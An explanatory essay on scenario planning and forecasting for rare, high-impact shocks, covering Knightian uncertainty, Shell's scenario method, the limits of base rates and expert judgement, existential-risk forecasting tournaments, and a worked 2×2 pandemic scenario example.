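# Scenario planning for rare, high-impact shocks when their probabilities are unknown

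## What scenario planning is and what it is meant to do

In scenario planning, a group describes several ways events could go and then tests its plans against each one. Armed forces, companies and governments use it, mostly for decisions whose results take years to appear. Its advocates recommend it above all for pandemics, financial crashes, wars and other shocks so rare or new that nobody can reliably estimate their probability. Whether it helps with such shocks is less certain than its popularity suggests.

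One such shock was the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, then an American staff officer, wrote the opening for a war game in which Japan went to war with a surprise air attack on the Pacific Fleet there. His fellow officers objected that the possibility was "so improbable that it did not constitute a proper basis for a maneuver". DeWeerd (1967) retells the episode from Ridgway's memoirs in *Political-Military Scenarios*.

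Suppose an admiral in 1940 had asked two advisers about this danger. A forecaster would give him a probability, such as a 3 per cent chance (an invented figure) that Japan attacks Pearl Harbor from the air before the end of 1941. A scenario planner would give him a few short narratives with no probabilities attached. In one, Japanese carriers reach Hawaii unseen and most of the battleships are out of action by midday. In another, Japan seizes the oil of the Dutch East Indies and leaves American bases alone. In a third, the two governments go on negotiating and no war comes. The planner would want the admiral to test the existing war plan against each narrative and notice how much of it depends on ships that are sunk in the first one.

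The 3 per cent figure lets the admiral weigh the cost of a precaution against the chance of needing it, but it is easy to round down to nothing. Ridgway's colleagues did much the same without having a figure. The narratives show the admiral what would break, but they don't help in judging whether the precaution is worth the money.

We know about Ridgway's war game because the attack happened. DeWeerd doesn't say how many other war games opened with attacks that never came, so this one example is limited evidence.

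### Scenarios, forecasts and two kinds of not knowing

A scenario is a description of one way the future could unfold, not a prediction. Writers on the subject have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what the word means. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found this complaint exaggerated. Most of the definitions are compatible, and together they describe a scenario as a possible and plausible story, set in the future, about forces outside the organisation. It also belongs to a set of scenarios that are real alternatives to one another. Governments often plan with a single worst case, which by this standard is only part of a scenario exercise.

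A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, and one can score it against the outcome. It is hard to judge a probability from a single outcome. The attack on Pearl Harbor would not have shown that the forecaster who gave it a 3 per cent chance was wrong, since things with a 3 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time.

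DeWeerd thought scenarios had an advantage over predictions of single events, because one mistake ruins such a prediction, whereas the credible parts of a well-made scenario make up for one weak element. His argument is fair if the purpose is to give players a setting in which to think, but it is false as a claim about likelihood, because every added detail can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true.

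Discussions of unknown probabilities usually start with the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight limited the word "risk", which ordinarily covers any danger, to cases in which people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar instances. They may know this from calculation, as with dice, or from records, as a fire insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to be grouped this way. His example, in a passage that the Foundation for Economic Education reprints, is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can make calculations about the decision, but there aren't enough similar decisions to show how often such calculations are wrong.

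Knight observed that people in this position still turn their opinions into odds, so many successes in so many trials, and then feel about those odds as they would about any others. He even held that for somebody facing one isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Anybody can state a probability for a war or a new pandemic, so the dispute about scenarios is over how much weight that number deserves in a decision when there is no group of similar cases to base it on.

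Knight's uncertainty concerns only probabilities. Policy analysts now often speak of deep uncertainty, which is broader. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. A new respiratory virus can easily produce all three problems. Epidemiologists may disagree about how it spreads and how far people will change their behaviour, nobody has a trusted probability for a severe second wave, and citizens differ over how many lost school days they would accept to prevent a death.

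### From war games to oil companies

The word "scenario" comes from theatre, and planners are usually said to have picked it up from Hollywood. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American defence research institute RAND, spent time with film people in the 1950s, and according to strategy+business, the writer Leo Rosten suggested the name to him. But DeWeerd, also at RAND, recalled that in the summer of 1944 a lieutenant general asked for the "scenario" of a recent military event. DeWeerd knew the word only from radio and film scripts and thought the general was joking.

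Kahn made scenarios into a planning tool. He wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to persuade the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, stresses that Kahn always presented these as hypothetical and saw no need for probabilities in them. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, Kahn held that people cannot predict the future but can plan for it better. Scenario writing developed around war games. DeWeerd recalls that while the United States had nuclear superiority, a game could open with two sentences announcing that one side had launched a surprise attack. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, planners became interested in limited wars, and scenarios had to explain what kept those wars limited. In one game with no opening scenario,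 the player for Britain responded to a Soviet threat by moving the British army to Colorado.

French planners developed a similar approach from a different starting point. According to Roels (2020), Gaston Berger founded an international centre for what he called *prospective* in 1957, and Bertrand de Jouvenel started his own groups from 1960. Durance (2012), in *De Gaston Berger à la Datar*, credits Berger with designing the idea and two officials with putting it into practice. They were Pierre Massé, at the state planning commission from 1959 to 1965, and Jérôme Monod at DATAR, the agency for regional development. Massé wanted an alternative to the single official forecast. UP' Magazine's *Foresight* places the first formal scenario method at DATAR at the end of the 1960s. The agency's early scenarios included a France of a hundred million inhabitants and farming without land. The state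 meant to shape what it was describing, so Andersson (2015), in *Governing the “Long-Term”*, treats *prospective* as a form of state expertise for ordering social change.

Shell began using scenarios after committing heavily to forecasting. In 1965 it introduced its Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system to bring discipline to cash-flow planning (Wilkinson and Kupers, *Living in the Futures*, 2013), with a six-year horizon. Pierre Wack, who later ran Shell's scenario work, recalled in *Scenarios* (1985) that managers had unconsciously designed the system for a world of "more of the same". Oil projects last longer than six years, so Shell also commissioned studies of the year 2000. One concluded that the industry's expansion could not continue and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers.

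Wack was then at Shell's French company and had read Kahn. France looked like a good place for a trial because it was unclear how much natural gas would become available there and whether the government would loosen an oil regime that favoured national firms. Combining two possibilities for each question gave four scenarios. Shell decided to try the method more widely in 1971. It recommended the method to the whole group in 1973, the year of the oil shock that made it famous, and then phased out the Unified Planning Machinery.

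In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson argues that Shell used its scenarios strategically as well as to manage its own uncertainty. The company wanted to answer claims that oil was a limited resource, made by the oil-exporting countries and the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to growth. DeWeerd had seen a similar practice in defence, where people wrote scenarios expressly to make a particular weapons system look good. He called this "far more dangerous and objectionable" than the other uses of scenarios.

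### Three families and what they do with probability

*The Current State of Scenario Development* (2007) counts more than two dozen techniques for developing scenarios. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the methods into three main schools, a division still in use. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, distinguishes them by whether they select for plausible, preferred or probable futures.

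Intuitive logics, the plausibility school, comes from Shell and is by far the most common approach. A group identifies the trends, actors and events driving an issue, then writes a few contrasting narratives that could each credibly happen. Practitioners generally refuse to say how likely each one is. Wack thought that numbers would make scenarios look like the forecasts he was trying to get managers away from. Millett reports that the planners who followed him wanted managers to treat every scenario in a set as equally likely, so that they would prepare for all of them. This makes more sense as a rule to give each scenario equal attention than as a literal probability assignment, which would give four scenarios a quarter each and leave no probability for any other future.

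Some early business scenarios included probabilities. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric, which finished its first scenarios before Shell did, gave intuitive probabilities to four futures for the American consumer market. Wilson dropped the practice after moving to the consultancy SRI International and working with Wack.

*La prospective*, the French school, starts from the future that people want. Planners compare futures by how desirable they are and work out what a government or firm would have to do to reach a good one. Probability plays at most a supporting role, because the future depends partly on what the client does. If DATAR, the state's regional planning agency, had learned that a region had a 70 per cent chance of losing its young people, the figure would have described the region's prospects without effective action by DATAR.

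Probabilistic modified trends is the family of methods that uses numerical probabilities. It includes trend-impact analysis, in which an analyst extends a past trend and then adjusts it for events that might disturb it, and cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how one development would raise or lower the chance of others. Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND, pioneered this work. Millett used a version of it in more than a hundred projects, mostly at the Battelle research institute. The team chose up to 24 factors, gave each two to four possible outcomes, and assigned every outcome a starting probability. Software then applied the experts' cross-impact judgements, moving each probability up to one or down to zero, and grouped the resulting scenarios by how often they occurred. The inputs are still opinions expressed as probabilities, and running the software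 does not test whether they are well calibrated.

### Four things "useful" can mean

People who recommend scenarios tend to promise several benefits. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, list a better understanding of causes, a challenge to conventional thinking and improved decisions. Crawford adds the survival and success of the organisation. To judge the evidence, it helps to divide the promises differently, into four effects that each need separate proof. A scenario exercise might widen the range of outcomes that people consider, improve their forecasts, change their decisions, or improve their results.

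Widening the range of futures people consider is the easiest aim to test, since a researcher can ask people before and after the exercise what they think could happen. It is also what Ridgway's colleagues most obviously needed. But a wider range may not help people act. Shell's early set at headquarters contained a surprise-free future, one in which host governments tripled their tax take, one with low economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power displaced oil. Wack judged that the set covered a wide span and that each story was consistent, but that top management could take no strategic action based on it. He did not attribute this to timidity, since the same managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling. For drilling, though, they had geological theory and similar rock structures to compare, which is close to Knight's group of instances.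 The scenarios presented the raw uncertainty without giving managers a basis for judging it.

Planners in the Shell tradition mostly do not claim that scenarios improve forecasts. But Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that scenarios can help to compensate for overconfidence. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, as when an executive is 90 per cent sure but turns out right 60 per cent of the time, so this part of the claim can be tested by scoring forecasts. Improving forecasts can also conflict with widening the range of futures that managers consider. For example, a manager who reads a gripping account of a currency collapse might raise its estimated probability from 2 per cent to 20. If collapses follow in about 2 per cent of comparable situations, the manager's forecast has become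 less accurate, even though the manager now takes a wider range of outcomes seriously.

A decision changes when an organisation does something it would otherwise not have done, such as building a stockpile or cancelling a refinery. Having scenarios on file is weak evidence that a decision has changed. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Only some of the companies could point to concrete shifts in investment, business model or risk management. The study concluded that many firms were ticking a box, although public reports may leave out decisions that scenarios did influence.

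Scenarios can also influence an organisation that at first rejects them. In 2006 the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios that gave commercial and foreign partners a large role in spaceflight. Over the following years the centre formed alliances with such partners, and Chermack and colleagues relay a case study that gives the scenario process some of the credit. The study's lead researcher had been a NASA insider for more than thirty years, which helped with detail but made detachment harder. Commercial spaceflight was also growing independently, so the centre might have formed the same alliances without the scenarios.

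Better results are the benefit decision-makers most want from scenario planning, and the hardest to demonstrate. Scenarios can change a decision for the worse. Most precautions against rare shocks go unused, so a wise one and a wasteful one look the same for years. To credit scenarios with a good result, one needs some idea of how the same people, or very similar people, would have fared without the exercise. We lack that kind of comparison even for Pearl Harbor. If the officers of 1940 had agreed to play Ridgway's game, they might have pressed for the fleet to move, or they might have left it where it was.

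## Why the probability of a rare shock is hard to estimate

A very small probability can still be known exactly. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, use the British national lottery to show this. Players in the original game chose six numbers out of 49. A prediction of the winning combination was almost certain to be wrong, but its chance of being right was known to be 1 in 13,983,816.

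Goodwin and Wright use the example to separate two senses of predictability. The first is whether forecasters can produce well-calibrated probabilities, which they can for the lottery. The second is how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and in this sense the lottery is hard to predict because no single guess has a decent chance of being right. A decision-maker mainly needs calibration. A county with good grounds for believing that its chance of a serious earthquake in the next ten years is 1 in 500 can work out how much reinforcement is worth paying for, even though the earthquake probably won't happen. The admiral of 1940 had no such grounds for an estimate. Three per cent isn't especially small, but nobody could have shown him that it was a better estimate than 0.3 per cent or 30 per cent.

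### Six ways to get the number wrong

Goodwin and Wright list six causes of poor calibration. They overlap, and one bad forecast can suffer from several of them.

The simplest reason is that there are few past cases. To estimate a probability from past frequencies, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and this set shrinks as the event is defined more narrowly. For example, the number of terrorist attacks of all kinds worldwide in a year is easier to predict than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week. Goodwin and Wright think there are no past analogies for something like the Gulf Stream stopping within twenty years.

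A large reference class can also be out of date or lack the worst cases. For example, a mortgage lender might have records of a million loans, all from twenty years of rising house prices, so its data include no slump. If it has recently started lending to people with poorer credit, the data also describe customers unlike its new ones.

Even with good data, an analyst can choose the wrong statistical model. On Black Monday, 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth. Goodwin and Wright repeat a calculation by the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb, who put the fall at 20 standard deviations from the mean. If price changes followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, a fall that large would happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe, so the normal distribution is probably the wrong model for them.

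Forecasters may also be wrong about what causes what. In the late 1980s, British government advisers reasoned that mad cow disease had probably come from scrapie, which sheep had carried for centuries without any known harm to people, and they judged the danger to humans remote. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Goodwin and Wright mention mad cow disease as a failure of expert prediction, but they illustrate causal error with global warming, where a strong correlation and a widely supported theory have not prevented challenges. That example is weaker because the theory also rests on well-tested physics.

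When there are too few cases for statistics, people rely on judgement, which has biases. In one study that Goodwin and Wright cite, more than 80 per cent of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70 per cent or better, while the survival rate for new businesses was as low as 33 per cent. People also tend to give vivid or recent events too high a probability and to treat things that have never happened as impossible, and they are bad at combining probabilities. If each of 100 components has a 90 per cent chance of working and they fail independently, the chance that all 100 work is about 1 in 38,000, yet people can easily feel that the system is fairly safe.

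Motives can also distort estimates of a rare shock's probability. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, point out that nobody gets credit for preventing a disaster that then doesn't occur. They ask whether airlines would have paid to armour cockpit doors before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their example is mostly about failing to act on a forecast, but an organisation that has reasons to avoid thinking about a danger may end up treating its probability as zero.

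The last cause is frame blindness, Goodwin and Wright's term for studying the wrong question. In one study they describe, Scottish textile firms saw other Scottish firms as their main competitors when foreign firms were the greater threat, so a better forecast of Scottish competition would not have helped. Scenario exercises can have the same problem. Goodwin and Wright ran one for the mortgage business of a large European bank a few months before the American sub-prime crisis. None of the directors raised anything that could lead to such a crisis, and the bank was considering taking on more sub-prime loans. All the participants were insiders, and Goodwin and Wright say they don't know whether outsiders would have raised the danger.

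### How little a clean record proves

A long run of years without a disaster is reassuring, and one can calculate how reassuring it ought to be. Suppose a shock has the same probability *p* every year and the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest annual probability that still fits the record tolerably well, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

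(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a shock has not occurred in n years of records, the 95 per cent upper bound on its annual probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a century without the event, the bound is about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, only about one century in twenty would pass without the event, so a higher rate looks doubtful. But the record is also compatible with a rate of 1 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 years without the event, and hardly anyone would believe that the probability had stayed the same for that long.

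Watching many risks at once provides only limited evidence about how likely each one is. Suppose a government tracks 100 independent risks and none of them happens in a given year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening that year, the probability of such a quiet year was 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90 per cent. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, it was 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The quiet year is therefore about two and a half times as likely on the lower figure. An official who initially found the two figures equally credible should now give the lower one a probability of about 71 per cent, which is too little to settle a tenfold disagreement. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the official would need more than three quiet years in a row for the whole list, or about 330 for a single risk. Real risks are also connected, since a war can cause a financial crash, and 100 connected risks provide less information than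 100 independent ones.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to check forecasters. If one expert puts the annual probability of a shock at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100, both will look right in nearly every year of their careers.

### What the standard methods can do

Statisticians have a body of theory for events larger than most of those on record. It starts from the fact that many quantities, share-price changes among them, have fat tails, which means that extreme values turn up far more often than the bell curve implies. In a common kind of fat tail, the chance of an event bigger than size *x* shrinks as a power of *x*:

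P(X > *x*) ≈ C*x*^(−α)

The exponent α controls how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If α is 3, events ten times as large are a thousand times as rare, but if it is 2, they are only a hundred times as rare. An analyst who can't tell which exponent is right will therefore be unsure by a factor of ten about the probability of an event ten times larger than any on record, even before considering other sources of uncertainty.

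Extreme value theory estimates how thick the tail of a distribution is from the largest observations alone, so that the many ordinary ones don't dominate the result. Goodwin and Wright point out that counting only the very largest events leaves too few for a precise estimate, while lowering the threshold adds less extreme events that bias it. Estimating the probability of an event larger than any yet seen requires extrapolation, which works only if the same process produces both moderate and giant events. That assumption is more plausible for the sea than for financial markets. Dutch engineers long designed Holland's coastal defences for a water level that the sea was expected to exceed once in 10,000 years, based on little more than a century of regular measurements.

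An event tree breaks a rare event into a sequence of more ordinary failures, so that analysts can estimate the probability of each from its own records and multiply the results. Suppose a power plant's main cooling pump fails in 1 year out of 100, the backup then fails 1 time in 100, and the operators then fail to improvise a solution 1 time in 10. The chance of losing cooling is 1 in 100,000 a year. This method helps because engineers can collect data on pumps, whereas people have trouble intuitively distinguishing a probability of 0.00001 from one of 0.0000001.

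Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for what has already gone wrong. If the main pump usually fails because of a flood, and that flood reaches the backup half the time, the middle figure should be 1 in 2, and the chance of losing cooling rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 2,000. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and caused a tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators. A tree also includes only the routes to disaster that somebody thought of, so it doesn't correct frame blindness.

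When there are no records even for the parts of a shock, analysts ask experts. Experts can be very well calibrated. Weather forecasters are the standard example, and they make a forecast every day and find out the next day whether it rained. Life-insurance underwriters may wait twenty years to learn whether they misjudged an applicant, and in a study by Wright and others they did not do much better than laypeople. Specialists in rare disasters are in a worse position than underwriters, because most will retire without seeing a single outcome. Goodwin and Wright conclude that the usual trust in expert judgement about such events is ill-founded.

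Pooling several experts' estimates removes some of the error. In a Delphi panel, members give estimates anonymously, see one another's answers, ideally with reasons, and revise over several rounds. Goodwin and Wright report a review of experiments in which Delphi panels beat a plain average of individuals' separate estimates in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five, lost in one and tied in two. Exchanging reasons seems to matter, since panellists who saw reasons changed their estimates less often but usually for the better. Most panels exchange only numbers. None of these comparisons tests whether events that a panel rates at 1 in 1,000 happen about that often. Pooling cancels errors that differ between experts but not those they share, which may be the larger problem for a shock nobody has experienced.

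In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price pools their opinions into an estimate of the probability. These markets have a good record on elections, sports and film awards, where the possible outcomes are few and well known. Goodwin and Wright find less evidence that they work for rare events, and nobody can write a contract on an event that no one has thought of. Traders also have little incentive to correct the price when an event is rare and far off. Suppose a contract on a disaster before 2050 trades at 2 cents, and a trader thinks it is worth a tenth of a cent. Betting against it would tie up most of a dollar for decades to make less than 2 cents, so a price twenty times too high could easily persist.

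### Forecasting tournaments on catastrophes

The most ambitious attempt to overcome these problems with human forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the superforecasters at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. Karger acknowledged that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

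Some of the disagreements were much wider. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 0.0001 per cent. The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters', yet if humanity still exists in 2030, that outcome will fit both forecasts almost equally well.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Pavel Atanasov and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without waiting for outcomes. Top forecasters have to predict one another's judgements, so organisers can score them at once. This rewards careful thought if the others are also thinking carefully. But it measures agreement among forecasters, so it also rewards any mistake they all share.

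Another approach is to look for early signs, events in the next few years that should change the long-run estimate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 attempt to do this with eleven people worried about AI catastrophe by 2100 and eleven sceptics. The worried group put the chance at 25 per cent and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. They expected the answer to the best short-term question they could find to narrow the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by about one point.

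In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the 172 questions in a forecasting tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. A rule that predicts every year that a rare shock will not happen likewise scores very well until the shock occurs.

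The no-change rule can fail quickly when conditions are changing. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little about calibration, but across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred. The institute also found that the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on the long-run dangers were all close to zero, so we can't use the scores to decide whether to believe the 6 per cent or the 1 per cent estimate.

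The 2025 report lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. A survey of the public that accompanied the tournament shows how much improvement is needed. When respondents gave odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their answers shifted by a factor of about a million, according to a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An institute employee in that discussion guessed, plausibly, that the tournament's own forecasters were less vulnerable to this effect, because the experts mostly had settled views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities.

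The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading AI models. In September the median forecast was a 0.04 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within twelve months, 1.1 per cent by the end of 2030 and 8.5 per cent by 2050. A panel of human experts had given 4.2 per cent for 2050 a few months earlier. The period to the end of 2030 is a little over four times as long as the twelve-month one, but its probability is 27 times as high. The danger may be about to rise steeply, or the models' answers may depend on how the question is asked, as the public's did, and nobody will be able to score the forecasts soon enough to find out.

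The institute takes these numbers seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's standing test of forecasting skill. A year after doubting that language models could compete with the best humans, de Neufville (2026) found in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions.

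But the gains come largely from questions that resolve within months. The Metaculus Cup runs for a season, and ForecastBench can score a forecast only once the outcome is known. Alexander leaves open how far the success carries over to other kinds of forecast, including what would happen if a government changed a policy. Long-range questions test forecasters properly but take a long time to score. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the researchers could not finish scoring them until 2022.

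### Which shocks have usable frequencies

The probabilities of some rare shocks can still be estimated. Earthquakes, pandemics and banking crises have happened many times, and calling them unknowable ignores the information in that record. Goodwin and Wright think forecasters can predict the worldwide numbers of earthquakes and hurricanes with good calibration.

Past frequencies give a useful estimate of the probability of an influenza pandemic, but not of a very severe one. Historians usually count four influenza pandemics since 1900, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which is a rate of about 3 per cent a year. The standard formula for small counts gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 1 to 8 per cent, which is wide but good enough to justify maintaining a vaccine industry. Only the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people. For a pandemic that severe, the same formula gives a range from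 about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 23 a year. Both ranges assume that the danger has stayed constant since 1900, despite antibiotics, air travel and a fivefold increase in population. The estimate also depends on which pandemics are counted, since including COVID-19, which came from a coronavirus, raises the total to five.

The table sorts some familiar shocks by how much help the record gives.

| Shock | Cases on record | What a base rate is worth |
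|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes and hurricanes in an active region | Many, from physical processes that change slowly | Reliable for ordinary sizes, extrapolation for the largest |
| National banking crises | More than a hundred since 1970 | Good for an average country, weaker for a particular one; crises also come in clusters |
| Influenza pandemics of any severity | Four since 1900 | Right to within a factor of three or four |
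| World wars; a pandemic as deadly as 1918 | Two; one | The range spans a factor of about 30 for two cases and 200 for one |
| A pandemic from an engineered virus; an AI catastrophe | None | A loose upper bound at best, and only if past years resemble future ones |

A planner can sometimes make a shock's probability easier to estimate by asking a broader question. There may be little basis for estimating the chance that a cyberattack closes a given port for a month. Closures from any cause, including storms, strikes, fires and attacks, have a longer record, and their overall probability may be all a planner needs to decide how much stock to hold inland. That figure won't help the port choose between a higher sea wall and better computer security, because it doesn't separate the causes.

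## Building scenarios from driving forces

A planner with no usable probability for a shock can still work out how it might happen and what it would damage. Wright and colleagues divide the Shell method for doing this, called intuitive logics, into eight stages that begin with a question and end with four written narratives. Planners build the scenarios from driving forces, which are the trends, actors and events behind an issue.

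Suppose that early in 2021 a regional health authority in England wants to prepare its hospitals for further waves of coronavirus. The authority and its choices are invented, except for one set of driving forces, which Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues drew up for an experiment in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025).

### From a question to four stories

In stage one, the group agrees on the issue and how far ahead to look. *The Futures Toolkit*, the British government's guide for officials, recommends at least five years and usually ten to twenty. The authority chooses five, which suits decisions about buildings and training. But an epidemic wave can rise and fall within three months, so these scenarios will need closer attention to timing than most.

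In stage two, participants list driving forces, first alone and then together, usually on sticky notes. Wright and colleagues word their sample notes neutrally, for example "extent of cooperation of local government officials". *The Futures Toolkit* recommends stating a direction, such as sustained economic growth in China. Neutral wording seems better for rare shocks, because once "sustained growth" is listed, participants are less likely to ask what happens if growth stops.

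In stage three the group sorts the notes into clusters and draws arrows from causes to effects. In the cluster from Derbyshire and colleagues, a new variant could weaken vaccine protection. Looser quarantine rules could lead to more social contact and foreign travel, and so to more cases. More cases and weaker protection would together increase hospital admissions and then deaths. The diagram doesn't yet show whether deaths will rise or fall.

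The group chooses directions in stage four. For each cluster it describes two outcomes that are as extreme as they can be while remaining plausible. At one end of the coronavirus cluster, no resistant variant appears and some restrictions stay in place. At the other, a resistant variant emerges and the government lifts every restriction. In stage five the group ranks the clusters by their impact on the issue and by how uncertain their outcomes are. The authority's results might look like this:

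| Cluster | One extreme | The other extreme | Impact on hospitals | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of later waves | Vaccines keep working | A resistant variant spreads | Very high | High |
| Public cooperation | People accept new restrictions | People ignore them | High | High |
| Staffing | Most nurses stay | Exhausted nurses leave in large numbers | High | Moderate |
| Funding | The budget grows | The budget shrinks | Moderate | Moderate |
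| Computer systems | They keep running | They fail for weeks | High | Low, because the group trusts the defences added after a 2017 cyberattack |

*The Futures Toolkit* ranks driving forces by importance and uncertainty. It advises officials to act now on those that are important and certain, and to build scenarios around those that are important but uncertain. Officials can track the uncertain but less important ones and "park" the rest. RIVM, the Dutch public-health institute, also ranks driving forces by these two criteria.

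The two clusters that combine the most impact with the most uncertainty become the axes of the scenarios. In stage six the authority crosses the two extremes of severity with the two extremes of cooperation to form a 2×2 matrix. In stage seven it writes a rough description in each of the four boxes.

| | People accept new restrictions | People ignore new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines keep working | Outbreaks stay small, and hospitals clear their backlog of operations | Local outbreaks are frequent but mostly mild, and wards are busy |
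| A resistant variant spreads | A long lockdown slows admissions while laboratories update the vaccine | Admissions pass capacity within weeks, and hospitals cancel everything except emergencies |

In stage eight, sub-groups turn each box into a story that gives the events in order and the reasons for each. In the bottom right-hand story, the variant might reach the region in October, the government might announce a lockdown in November that few people obey, and by Christmas the hospitals might be short of oxygen. The authority can then check its plan for extra beds against all four stories.

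According to *The Futures Toolkit*, a group needs about two hours to list and map the drivers and at least four or five more to build the scenarios. Some exercises last several days. Researchers often call the 2×2 matrix the standard approach to scenario planning, but *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) shows that even planners of the same school interpret it very differently.

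### How rare shocks drop out

The matrix is easy to explain because it leaves out most of the possible combinations. Five clusters with two outcomes each can combine in 32 ways. If each of the four stories specifies an outcome for every cluster, the authority has left out 28 combinations. *The Futures Toolkit* advises starting from at least ten critical uncertainties, and ten with two outcomes each can combine in 1,024 ways.

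Four scenarios can't cover every combination of uncertainties. For ordinary planning this may not matter much, since many of the missing combinations resemble the ones included. It matters more for disasters, which often require several things to go wrong together. A resistant variant in the same month as a computer failure, for example, could be much worse than either alone. Wright and Goodwin note that scenario writers do work lesser uncertainties into the storylines, so a computer failure could still appear in one of them. But the procedure doesn't require this, and a different pair of axes might have produced quite different scenarios.

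Deloitte's pandemic scenarios show how much a two-axis matrix can leave out. According to Ross Dawson's *Using scenario planning to see the world past COVID-19*, Deloitte identified five fundamental uncertainties but built its matrix from two of them, the severity of the disease and the level of collaboration within and between countries. The other three, the health system's response, the economic consequences and social cohesion, did not get axes of their own.

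Some groups combine several uncertainties into one axis to try to keep those that would otherwise be dropped. The British government's Net Zero Society project had an axis running from low to high "growth and tech progress". It combined productivity growth, the price of low-carbon transport, and investment in new homes that meet climate targets. This assumes that the three move together, so the matrix leaves out a future with fast growth and badly insulated houses.

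A less obvious weakness of the ranking by uncertainty in stage five is that it works only if people know what they are uncertain about. A group that is confident a shock won't happen will rate its outcome as nearly certain, and the procedure then drops it from the scenarios. The authority in the example is confident about its computers, so it never builds a story around their failure. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's health service, and the service shut down its systems across the country during the pandemic. Ridgway's colleagues, who thought an attack on Pearl Harbor too improbable to rehearse, could have dropped it the same way.

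Each scenario must follow from causes that are already visible, which rules out some shocks. Wright and Goodwin describe workshops at a large British defence company where employees sometimes proposed a meteor striking the Earth or an alien invasion. Neither event follows from anything in the present that a group could put in a cluster, so neither belongs in an intuitive-logics scenario. The same can apply to natural disasters, industrial accidents and malicious rumours. Some of these, such as earthquakes, have better-known frequencies than most rare shocks, so the method can exclude a danger even when good statistics on it exist.

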